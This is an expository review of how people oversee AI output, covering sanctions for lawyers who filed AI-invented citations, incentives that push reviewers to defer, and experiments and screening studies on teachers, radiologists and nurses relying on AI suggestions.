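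Accountability also weakens when people share work. In the court orders Vaquill summarizes, one firm put another firm's AI-assisted outline into a brief without checking it, and some lawyers signed documents they had not reviewed. Each may have assumed that someone else had checked. The students who off-loaded responsibility onto the cockpit aid behaved similarly. Some lawyers also used AI to do the checking. In *Mata*, one asked ChatGPT whether an invented case was real, and the answer was yes. The lawyer in *Noland* ran the briefs through other AI systems to look for errors.

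The legal rule also requires less in practice than it seems to, because courts rarely ask how a lawyer checked the citations until a false one comes to light. Although "reasonable inquiry" describes a process and lawyers know about it before they file, most of the time they face something closer to outcome accountability, with an uncertain chance of detection. If a false citation is found, the penalty depends partly on how honestly the lawyer responds, so the fines don't reflect only the failure to check.

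### What a count of failures leaves out

The database cannot show what share of AI errors lawyers catch, because a lawyer who looks up an invented case, finds nothing and deletes it leaves no public record. The 361 US decisions about lawyers in 2026 all involve errors that lawyers missed, and they are compatible with almost any catch rate. If AI systems had put invented cases into 1,000 drafts, and every draft in which lawyers missed them had led to a decision, lawyers would have caught the problem in 64% of the drafts. With 100,000 such drafts, the catch rate would be 99.6%.

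The record also leaves out failures that nobody detected. Charlotin notes that false citations in court filings must be more common than the decisions about them. Invented cases are also easier to expose than subtler mistakes. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that AI errors in legal work include arguments that quietly harm the client. An opponent has a strong reason to report a case that does not exist, but little reason to report a weak argument. The record therefore makes lawyers look careless by omitting the errors they caught, and makes them look better than they are by omitting the errors nobody noticed. The record does not show which effect is larger.

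The rising count does not prove that penalties are useless either. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer trainees at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If lawyers use AI for far more documents, the number of missed errors can rise even as lawyers catch a larger share of them. There is also no comparison group of lawyers who face no penalties. Some judges have still concluded that small fines don't work. In March 2026 a federal appeals court wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate" and ordered two lawyers to pay $15,000 each, plus their opponents' costs.

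### When blame encourages deference

Lawyers who check citations can safely reject anything doubtful, because a court may punish them for keeping a false case but nobody will punish them for deleting a real one they could not find. Most people who review AI output lack this advantage, and in many other jobs wrongly rejecting an output is riskier for the reviewer than wrongly accepting one.

The difference can arise without any official penalty. An override carries the reviewer's name and contradicts a system that the organisation chose and paid for, so if it turns out badly, people know who made the decision. A reviewer who accepted a wrong output can say that the system recommended it and that anyone else would have agreed. Suppose others blame the reviewer for 60% of wrong overrides but only 10% of missed errors, and that blame does equal harm to the reviewer in either case. By the formula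 in the section on payment, the reviewer then does best to override only when the output is more than 86% likely to be wrong (0.6/0.7).

Research on other kinds of work makes this plausible. Tetlock and Mellers describe how people who fear blame for outcomes move towards the consensus, as some fund managers do, reasoning that an employer can't fire everyone. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often makes people work harder and decide better, but that trying to anticipate what a third party wants can make their decisions worse. Neither point comes from measuring how blame affects people who review AI output. The effect could reverse in an organisation that has just had a scandal over an error its staff approved, because reviewers might start rejecting good outputs to protect themselves.

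A reviewer who agrees with an automated system can still be blamed when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for such a failure, even if the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

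A reviewer can therefore face pressure in both directions. On an ordinary day, overriding the system causes trouble, so agreeing is easier. After a disaster, investigators ask why the reviewer agreed. The daily pressure probably influences behaviour more because it is frequent and certain, while the disaster may never come. If reviewers had no time or information to catch the error, blaming them only afterwards punishes them without giving anyone a useful reason to check.

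Courts sometimes consider whether a lawyer had a real chance to check a filing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. In *Withers*, by contrast, the court fined local lawyers who had not written or reviewed the filings, and removed them from the case. That is harsh if they had no real chance to check the filings, but it gives other local lawyers a reason to insist on a chance to review what is filed.

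### A penalty for the provider

Another option is to penalise the organisation that sells the oversight instead of the individual who performs it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models this for services that must meet Article 14 of the AI Act. Clients cannot tell whether a provider's reviewers can catch errors, because good AI output looks the same with or without a capable reviewer. A provider could make its promise of capable review believable by agreeing to pay a penalty if the service fails. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, asks how large a penalty the courts would enforce.

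Let *v* be the value of the job and θ the chance that the client can prove a failure when one occurs. To compensate the client on average, the penalty must be at least *v*/θ. If clients can prove half of all failures, the penalty must be at least twice the value of the job. The provider must also be able to afford it, and a court must be willing to enforce it. If the court allows compensation only for the actual loss, the penalty can't be high enough unless clients can prove every failure.

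Failures are harder for clients to prove if the provider checks the AI's work with tools built on the same model, because the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose clients could otherwise prove 60% of failures, and this overlap reduces the figure by a quarter, to 45%. The penalty must rise from about 1.7 to 2.2 times the value of the job.

Since a 2015 judgment, English courts can enforce a penalty larger than the loss if it protects a legitimate interest, and Bauer considers whether keeping capable human reviewers could count as one. In the model, courts recognise that interest only if the market distinguishes real oversight from a pretence. Large penalties make that distinction possible, but only if courts enforce them. The model's main result is that, because of this circularity, expectations can settle in either of two states. In one, courts enforce large penalties and real oversight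 pays. In the other, courts award only compensation and real oversight does not pay. With Bauer's figures for England, the dividing line is a penalty of 1.77 times the loss. For the United States and Austria, the model has only the compensation state.

Bauer chose these figures to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. The model also leaves out penalties for individual reviewers, so it is not evidence about whether blame makes them defer. But it puts the cost of failure on the organisation that decides how many cases each reviewer handles and how much training they get. A provider with that much at stake has good reason to give its reviewers more time, but it could also threaten to dismiss whoever approved the faulty output, which would shift the blame back to the reviewer.

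## Professionals judging test cases: teachers, radiologists and nurses

Researchers cannot impose a court's penalties on participants, but they can recruit people who do the job being studied. Teachers know how to mark and radiologists know how to read X-rays, so experiments with them avoid the objection that crowd workers lack the relevant skills. The stakes are still hypothetical, because the participants' decisions don't affect any pupil's mark or patient's treatment.

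### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers, with about 20 years' experience on average, to review a mark that was plainly wrong. Each teacher saw one invented exercise in their own subject, with five answers that the researchers had already labelled right or wrong, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10.

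For some teachers, four of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also randomly told each teacher that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI grader. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

The researchers donated €0.50 to charity for every completed survey. Teachers earned nothing themselves, and the donation did not depend on how carefully they answered. The median teacher finished the 21-question survey in 7.2 minutes.

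The main measure was the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of three points.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for work worth 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5 for work worth 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues estimate that when the mark was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.302 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. Because the label each teacher saw was random, both figures estimate the same effect, and the interval around the adjusted figure easily includes the raw one. The label probably lowered the pupil's mark by between 0.1 and 0.5 points.

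When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference. The interval around that estimate is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a test that combined all the teachers found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

The shortfall under the colleague label matters more for oversight than the difference between the labels. Teachers who thought the low mark came from a colleague still marked the work 1.39 points too low on average, more than four fifths of the shortfall under the AI label. Most of the shortfall is therefore not specific to AI. Any suggested mark might have pulled teachers towards it. Some may also have had their own reasons for not awarding 8, since teachers do not all mark by adding up right answers. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

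The study doesn't show what share of teachers caught the error either. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or awarded the 8, the averages would mean that 54% corrected a colleague's harsh mark and 47% corrected the AI's. But the averages would be the same if every teacher had noticed the error and raised the mark only about halfway. And because the suggested mark was always wrong, the study can't measure how often teachers override correct marks.

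### Why the label mattered

After marking, teachers rated the grader's ability, fairness and other qualities. Goulas and colleagues calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks, and suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. Teachers who had just left a mark unchanged may also have rated the grader more highly to justify that decision.

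The effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that staff who are comfortable with technology make better overseers. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade pupils and had ethical doubts about it, so stated attitudes were again a poor guide to reliance.

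### From one invented exercise to a real class

Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to detect subtle ones. That follows only if the teachers tried as hard as they do at work. Anyone can count four right answers out of five in seconds, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged probably either didn't bother to count or didn't want to contradict the grader. A teacher who knows the pupil, and may have to defend the mark to the pupil's parents, has more reason to count and to correct the grader. In that respect, the experiment probably overstates how many harsh marks teachers would leave unchanged at work.

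In other respects, the experiment by Goulas and colleagues makes the job too easy. A teacher grading 25 essays has to decide whether each answer is right before noticing that the total is wrong, and may be tired by the twentieth. The researchers acknowledge that their checklist removed the uncertainty about whether each answer was right, so the results reflect reluctance to overrule a source more than the ability to find errors.

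The exercise was also invented, so teachers could not use any knowledge of a pupil's circumstances. In their comments, they mentioned illness, learning difficulties and troubled homes as things an AI grader would not know about. Schools also have a second check that the experiment lacked, because pupils complain about marks that are too low. They rarely complain about marks that are too high, so lenient errors may last longer in a real school, even though the AI label made no clear difference to such errors in the experiment.

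### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Nikhil Agarwal and Alex Moehring, who also worked on the fact-checking experiment described earlier, found a different problem among radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they and their colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw an AI system's estimate of the probability of each abnormality, and sometimes saw the patient's clinical history. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

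The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own closer to them but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI had no access to, reduced their average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the missing benefit with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

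log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds before seeing it).

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1. The estimated values were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by ten. The correct probability is then 71%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would reach only about 35%.

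Giving good advice too little weight wastes some of its value but should not make anyone perform worse than they would without it. The radiologists did perform worse when the AI was unsure. The researchers attribute this to a second error, treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own when both came from the same X-ray. The two main abnormalities were present in about 15% of cases, so a radiologist who sees an AI estimate of 30% becomes more suspicious, counting twice whatever shadow produced that estimate. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although the correct adjustment was downwards.

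This experiment has better evidence on stakes than most. Some of the radiologists could win a $120 gift card for accuracy, but this did not significantly affect how accurate they were. The prize was modest, because the researchers were already paying the radiologists' companies $7.50 to $13 per case.

A more informative test compared the participants, working without AI, with the hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. On the two main abnormalities, both groups disagreed with the specialists about 19% of the time, so the participants seem to have read X-rays about as well for a study as the original radiologists had for patients. On a wider set of findings, the participants did about two percentage points worse under one way of classifying doubtful reports. They were also different people from the original radiologists, so they could have been more skilled but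 tried less hard. Comparing the same people in both settings, as researchers have done with mammography readers, avoids that problem.

The comparison also covers only work without AI. It suggests that the participants made a normal effort to read X-rays, but not that they would treat an AI's estimate the same way if a patient's treatment depended on it.

### Nursing students misled by a prediction

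Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University found that people relied too much on AI in an experiment they summarised in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). According to Ohio State's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), the full paper is *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025.

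The summary calls the participants "nurses", but only 12 were licensed. The other 450 were nursing students, mostly undergraduates, who joined through a course activity, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The study is better evidence about trainees than about experienced nurses.

Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They worked without AI, with a predicted chance of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes. Participants performed well if they were more concerned about patients who were heading for an emergency than about those who weren't.

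When the prediction was most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When it was most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. Performance could fall by more than 100% because it was measured by how much more concern participants showed for emergencies than for other patients. Suppose their average ratings without AI were 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients. A 100% fall would mean equal concern for both groups, and a 120% fall would mean slightly more concern for the patients who were not in danger.

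The AI did badly on some cases that participants found easy on their own, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain their failures with it. The notes didn't help much. Participants mostly followed the AI's prediction, shown as a solid red bar, even when the notes pointed to data that contradicted it.

Morey and colleagues say that lack of effort does not explain the results, because participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. But people who do not look closely can't tell them apart either. To distinguish inability from lack of effort, researchers would have to vary the stakes or measure how long participants spent on the patient's data. A nurse on a ward can also visit the patient, which would expose some bad predictions, although a nurse with a dozen patients may use the prediction to decide whom to visit.

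The figures of 96% to 120% are for the AI at its worst, so they do not show how much harm it would do on an ordinary ward.

### How professionals can err in opposite directions

These studies disagree partly because the quality of the advice differed. A reviewer who always moves halfway from their own opinion to the AI's can appear to rely on it too much or too little, depending on which opinion was right. If the work deserves an 8 and the reviewer starts at 8 while the AI suggests 5, the reviewer will settle on 6.5 and appear to rely on the AI too much. If the reviewer starts at 5 and the AI suggests 8, the reviewer will also settle on 6.5 but appear to rely on it too little.

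Every suggestion in the teacher experiment was wrong, so any movement towards a suggestion counted as a failure. The radiologists' AI was better than most of them, so reluctance to follow it usually counted as a failure. These results therefore don't show whether teachers or radiologists are more deferential by temperament.

The groups probably do differ in real ways, too. Radiologists have years of practice at forming their own view of an X-ray, and those in the study worked at their own pace. A nursing student has less reason to trust a first impression over a confident prediction shown as a red bar. But experience does not reliably protect against wrong advice, since professional pilots in simulated flights shut down a healthy engine after a false warning. The form of the advice may also matter, because a radiologist who sees "30%" still has to decide what it means, while a teacher who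 sees a completed mark can leave it as it is.

### What a job title leaves out

Professionals in the same job also differ a great deal in how much they gain from AI. In the X-ray experiment, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with AI on the two main abnormalities. Martin (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* and found that radiologists gained more if they were less accurate without AI, and if their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. But these traits predict little. A radiologist whose confidence was one standard deviation better matched to their accuracy gained about half a percentage point more, while the gains on individual patients had a standard deviation of more than nine points.

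The differences persist when real patients depend on the result. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) analyzes 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists at a US health system read for blood clots in the lungs. For many of the scans, the radiologists used an AI tool that flagged likely clots. Even after five years with the tool, some radiologists rejected half of its flags and others accepted nearly all of them. Years of experience had no clear relationship with how often radiologists agreed with the tool.

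The average rejection rate also fell over time, from 30% of flags in the first year to 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say this could mean the radiologists had learned when the tool was right, or that they had stopped questioning it. Under either explanation, a one-day experiment in the first year would have poorly predicted the rejection rate in the second.

Rejection rates also don't measure how many errors the radiologists caught. Suppose they reject 12% of flags. If 25% of the flags are false, they must be missing at least half of the false ones. If only 5% are false, more than half of their rejections are mistakes. A hospital could measure how many errors its radiologists catch by adding flags it knows are false, but it would have to test enough radiologists to see how much they differ.

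## Breast screening: the same readers in the laboratory and the clinic

Few studies of reliance on AI test the same professionals both in an experiment and at work. Researchers have made that comparison in breast screening, where a missed cancer can be fatal. Much of this research involves no AI, but it shows how much results in the laboratory can differ from results in the clinic.

Screening programmes offer a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, to women who have no symptoms. A reader, usually a radiologist, examines four images for each woman and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Cancer is rare and can look much like normal tissue. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports that screening finds 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women in the UK, which invites women every three years, and 4.2 per 1,000 in the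 US, where screening is annual. Another 2.9 women per 1,000 in the UK and 0.9 in the US develop symptoms of cancer between screenings, either because it grew in the meantime or because readers missed it. Recalls that turn out to be unnecessary are much more common, affecting about 33 per 1,000 women screened in the UK and 93 in the US.

### Skill and detection can move in opposite directions

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had originally read for patients, mixed with others that were new to them. The researchers chose sets that contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. They compared each radiologist's laboratory decisions with the original clinical ones. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (P = 0.035), counting both the cancers they found and the healthy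 women they correctly cleared. They also differed less from one another in the clinic (P < 0.01).

If this laboratory effect extends to AI oversight, professionals can tell right outputs from wrong ones better than experiments suggest. But the choice of past cases can distort a comparison between the laboratory and the clinic. If screening found most of the cancers in a set, the original readings will look good because the original readers caught those cancers.

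Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found that radiologists missed more cancers at work than in a laboratory. Over nine months, they added 100 test cases, half of them with cancer, to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but the cases carried invented names and records, and nobody reported recognising one. They added the cases so slowly that the share of women with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after the last test case, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory in about three hours.

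| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible. Evans and colleagues attribute the misses to the rarity of cancer in the clinic, an example of the low-prevalence effect. Earlier experiments had found the effect in laypeople, even when they had unlimited time to view each image.

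The researchers doubt that motivation explains the result, because radiologists should care more about patients than about a test. But the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, and a clinic may have more interruptions. The clinical miss rate of 30% comes from a single reading of each of 50 cancers, so the true rate for these cases could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. It is not an estimate of how many cancers screening usually misses, because some of the cancers came from mammograms that earlier readers had passed as normal.

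A laboratory study can underestimate how well radiologists tell cancer from healthy tissue and still overestimate the share of cancers they find at work, because readers who expect a lot of cancer will recall women on weaker evidence. Suppose a radiologist finds 80% of cancers and wrongly recalls 10% of healthy women at work, but finds 85% and wrongly recalls 19% in the laboratory. By the signal detection model described earlier, this radiologist is slightly worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue in the laboratory.

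But greater willingness to recall women doesn't fully explain the Boston figures. Under the same model, if the laboratory readers had become reluctant enough to cut their false alarms from 27% to 20%, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers, well short of 30%. The remaining difference may be due to chance, or readers may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. Both studies are small, and their results still conflict on whether readers are more skilled at work than in the laboratory.

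The low-prevalence effect is the more worrying of the two findings for someone deciding whether to rely on a human check. In a reliance experiment where the AI is wrong in a third of cases, reviewers may catch a larger share of its errors than they would if errors were rare. A hospital can avoid this problem by testing its readers with seeded cases in their ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did.

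Laboratory tests may also be poor at picking out the best readers. Miglioretti and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree on whether radiologists who do well on test sets also do well in practice. In one study of 27 US radiologists, the rates at which they correctly cleared healthy women in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.41.

### Two hours without a break

Reviewers who see few errors might also get worse at spotting them as the day goes on. During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They also got worse after half an hour. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes how this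 decline, called the vigilance decrement, led to rules on rest. Staff who read cervical screening samples, for example, must take a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

The 2016 trial by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested whether a vigilance decrement reduces cancer detection in English breast screening. Two readers examine every woman's mammograms, normally working through a batch in the same order. If both get tired, neither is fresh for the women at the end. In a random half of 37,688 batches, the two readers worked in opposite orders, so that at least one would be fairly fresh for each woman. The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres.

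Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite directions and 0.87% when they worked in the same direction. The trial was designed to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.02 to 0.04 points, excludes a gain of that size. Working in opposite directions also didn't make the two readers disagree more often, which it would have done if a fresh reader had kept spotting cancers that a tired one missed.

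In 30 of the centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision. The typical batch also had only 35 women in it and would have taken about 40 minutes, which may be too short for performance to decline much. The 2024 paper therefore used the trial's data to follow readers over longer sessions. After reading 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break, which took most readers more than two hours, they found as large a share of the cancers as they did at the start. Over the same stretch, the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

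A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, did find that radiologists' cancer detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while their false alarms fell by 19%. Readers in both countries may have become more reluctant to recall women as a session went on. The English readers may have done so without missing more cancers because they began by recalling women on very slight evidence.

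The English results mean that vigilance experiments are a poor guide to how long a professional can review cases. An observer who looked away could miss Mackworth's signal, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides. English readers can also rest when they feel tired. Someone who reviews an AI system's reports at their own pace has similar advantages, but someone who supervises a moving machine is in much the same position as the radar operator.

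There are still reasons for caution. English readers must read at least 5,000 cases a year, and their centres review missed cancers every month, while many people who check AI output get no such practice or feedback. NIHR's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn’t decline over time* says the trial's findings apply only to programmes with two readers. A steady detection rate also doesn't rule out the low-prevalence effect, because a reader who expects almost no cancers may miss some from the first case onwards.

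### Wrong AI suggestions in the laboratory

The best-known experiment on AI errors in mammography used suggestions falsely attributed to an AI. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that includes categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

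| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The fall in accuracy can't be attributed entirely to the AI, because the researchers did not test the radiologists without it, as Diagnostic Imaging reports. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder. The study also counted a rating one category away from the right one as an error, even if it would have led to the same decision about the patient.

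A later experiment in Milan found less deference. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. According to Human-AI Coevolution's *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of those cases. They followed it in about 17% when they also saw a heatmap of the areas behind the AI's rating.

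Unlike Dratsch and colleagues, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared readings with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system had missed 14 of the cancers. The readers found a median of 71% of these on their own but only 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that their gaze settled on these images slightly less often with the AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

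Deference to the AI can't be the whole explanation, because the readers also did better on the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, correctly passing 21% of them without AI and 39% with it. The readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone the second time. Under the signal detection model, enough added reluctance to explain the improvement on healthy women would by itself have cut detection of the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%, more than half of the drop.

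The AI's scores may also have reassured readers, who can take a low score as a sign that a doubtful area is harmless. The system marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the marks scored between 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it as suspicious without AI, but only two did with the AI's marks in view.

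### A rising detection rate and the errors of AI

Screening programmes have reported good results with AI. The largest study is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between 2021 and 2023. The AI system tagged 57% of examinations as "normal". It also had a "safety net", which showed a warning if a radiologist found nothing suspicious in an examination that the AI rated highly suspicious. The warning marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

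After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and did not recall more women. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so women were not randomly assigned to the groups, and some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the system. But MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial cited in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), also found about one more cancer per 1,000 women.

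Not every programme has seen a gain. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports no significant change in detection or recalls at a US practice after it adopted AI. At usual US rates, though, the practice would have found only about a hundred cancers in each period, too few to rule out an increase as large as the German one. There is also a discouraging precedent. US clinics adopted an older technology, computer-aided detection, on a large scale, and later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit, as the radiologist Filippo Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

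Much of the German gain in detection came from the AI catching errors that the readers had made. The safety net appeared 2,233 times, radiologists changed their minds 1,077 times, and 204 of the women had cancer. The higher detection rate therefore does not show that radiologists catch the AI's errors, which can only be judged from the examinations that the AI had tagged as normal.

| Examinations tagged "normal" | Radiologists used AI | Radiologists did not use AI |
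|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

If the radiologists using AI had found cancers at the same rate as the others, they would have found about 36 instead of 20. They also spent a median of only 16 seconds on each of these examinations, compared with 30 seconds for examinations without a tag or warning. Both findings are consistent with automation bias, but the evidence is weak because the counts are small and unadjusted, and some radiologists used the AI software mainly for examinations already tagged as normal. Nobody yet knows how many cancers each group missed, so we can't tell what share of cancers each group caught.

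The safety net helped radiologists find 204 cancers, far more than the 16 they may have missed because they were using AI. A programme can therefore find more cancers even while its readers get worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, with 15% fewer recalls. When radiologists using AI overruled a "normal" tag and recalled a woman, they were wrong about 94 times for each cancer they found.

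On average, then, this human check contributes very little. It might matter much more if the AI suddenly got worse. But the radiologist Paola Clauser, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that hospitals regularly test the AI on a separate set of cases.

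The German figures also show how unusual the laboratory conditions are. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, 14 of the AI's 20 negative results were wrong. In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer for about every 5,800 examinations tagged as normal. If readers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, they could catch even fewer at work than the 39% caught in the experiment. Responsibility for real patients could instead make them catch more, and no study here measures the net effect.

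Leaving the easy cases to the AI would not eliminate the low-prevalence effect either. Jeremy Wolfe, a researcher on the Boston study, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half of all cases would raise the share of remaining cases with cancer only from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

### False alarms are easier to reject than omissions

Readers are much more willing to overrule an AI that raises an alarm. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, panels discussed the examinations that either a radiologist or the AI had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, panels recalled 14.2% of the women flagged only by a radiologist but 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged only by a radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged only by the AI.

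Part of that difference is because panels that recall only the most suspicious cases will find cancer in a larger share of them. Counting all flags avoids this problem. About 1% of the AI's flags led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 0.5% of the radiologists' flags, so the panels were probably too sceptical of the AI. The researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* think this scepticism may hide some of the benefit of AI.

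Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, found the same mixture of useful and harmful scepticism with a Google system. They took past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, replaced the second reader with the AI, and had 22 NHS readers settle the cases that needed arbitration. Either the first reader or the AI had flagged 11.8% of the healthy women before arbitration, and 3.2% were still marked for recall afterwards.

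But the readers also rejected the AI's correct decision to recall 93 women with cancer. The original screening had found only 13 of these cancers, and the other 80 were found later, so accepting the AI's advice might have led to earlier treatment. The readers had some excuse, because in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place. Where earlier mammograms were available, readers said these had influenced about two thirds of their decisions on the 93 women. Information that the AI lacked usually helps a human reviewer, but here it may sometimes have contributed to readers rejecting a correct warning.

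The readers in that study knew that their decisions would not affect any patient. De Vries and colleagues observed live screening in Aberdeen, where the AI flagged 1,345 women whom two readers had already decided not to recall. A further review of these cases led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses. Of these reviews, 63% took no more than 30 seconds. It is too early to say whether the reviewers were right not to recall the other 1,290 women, because the number who had cancer will become clearer only after three years of follow-up.

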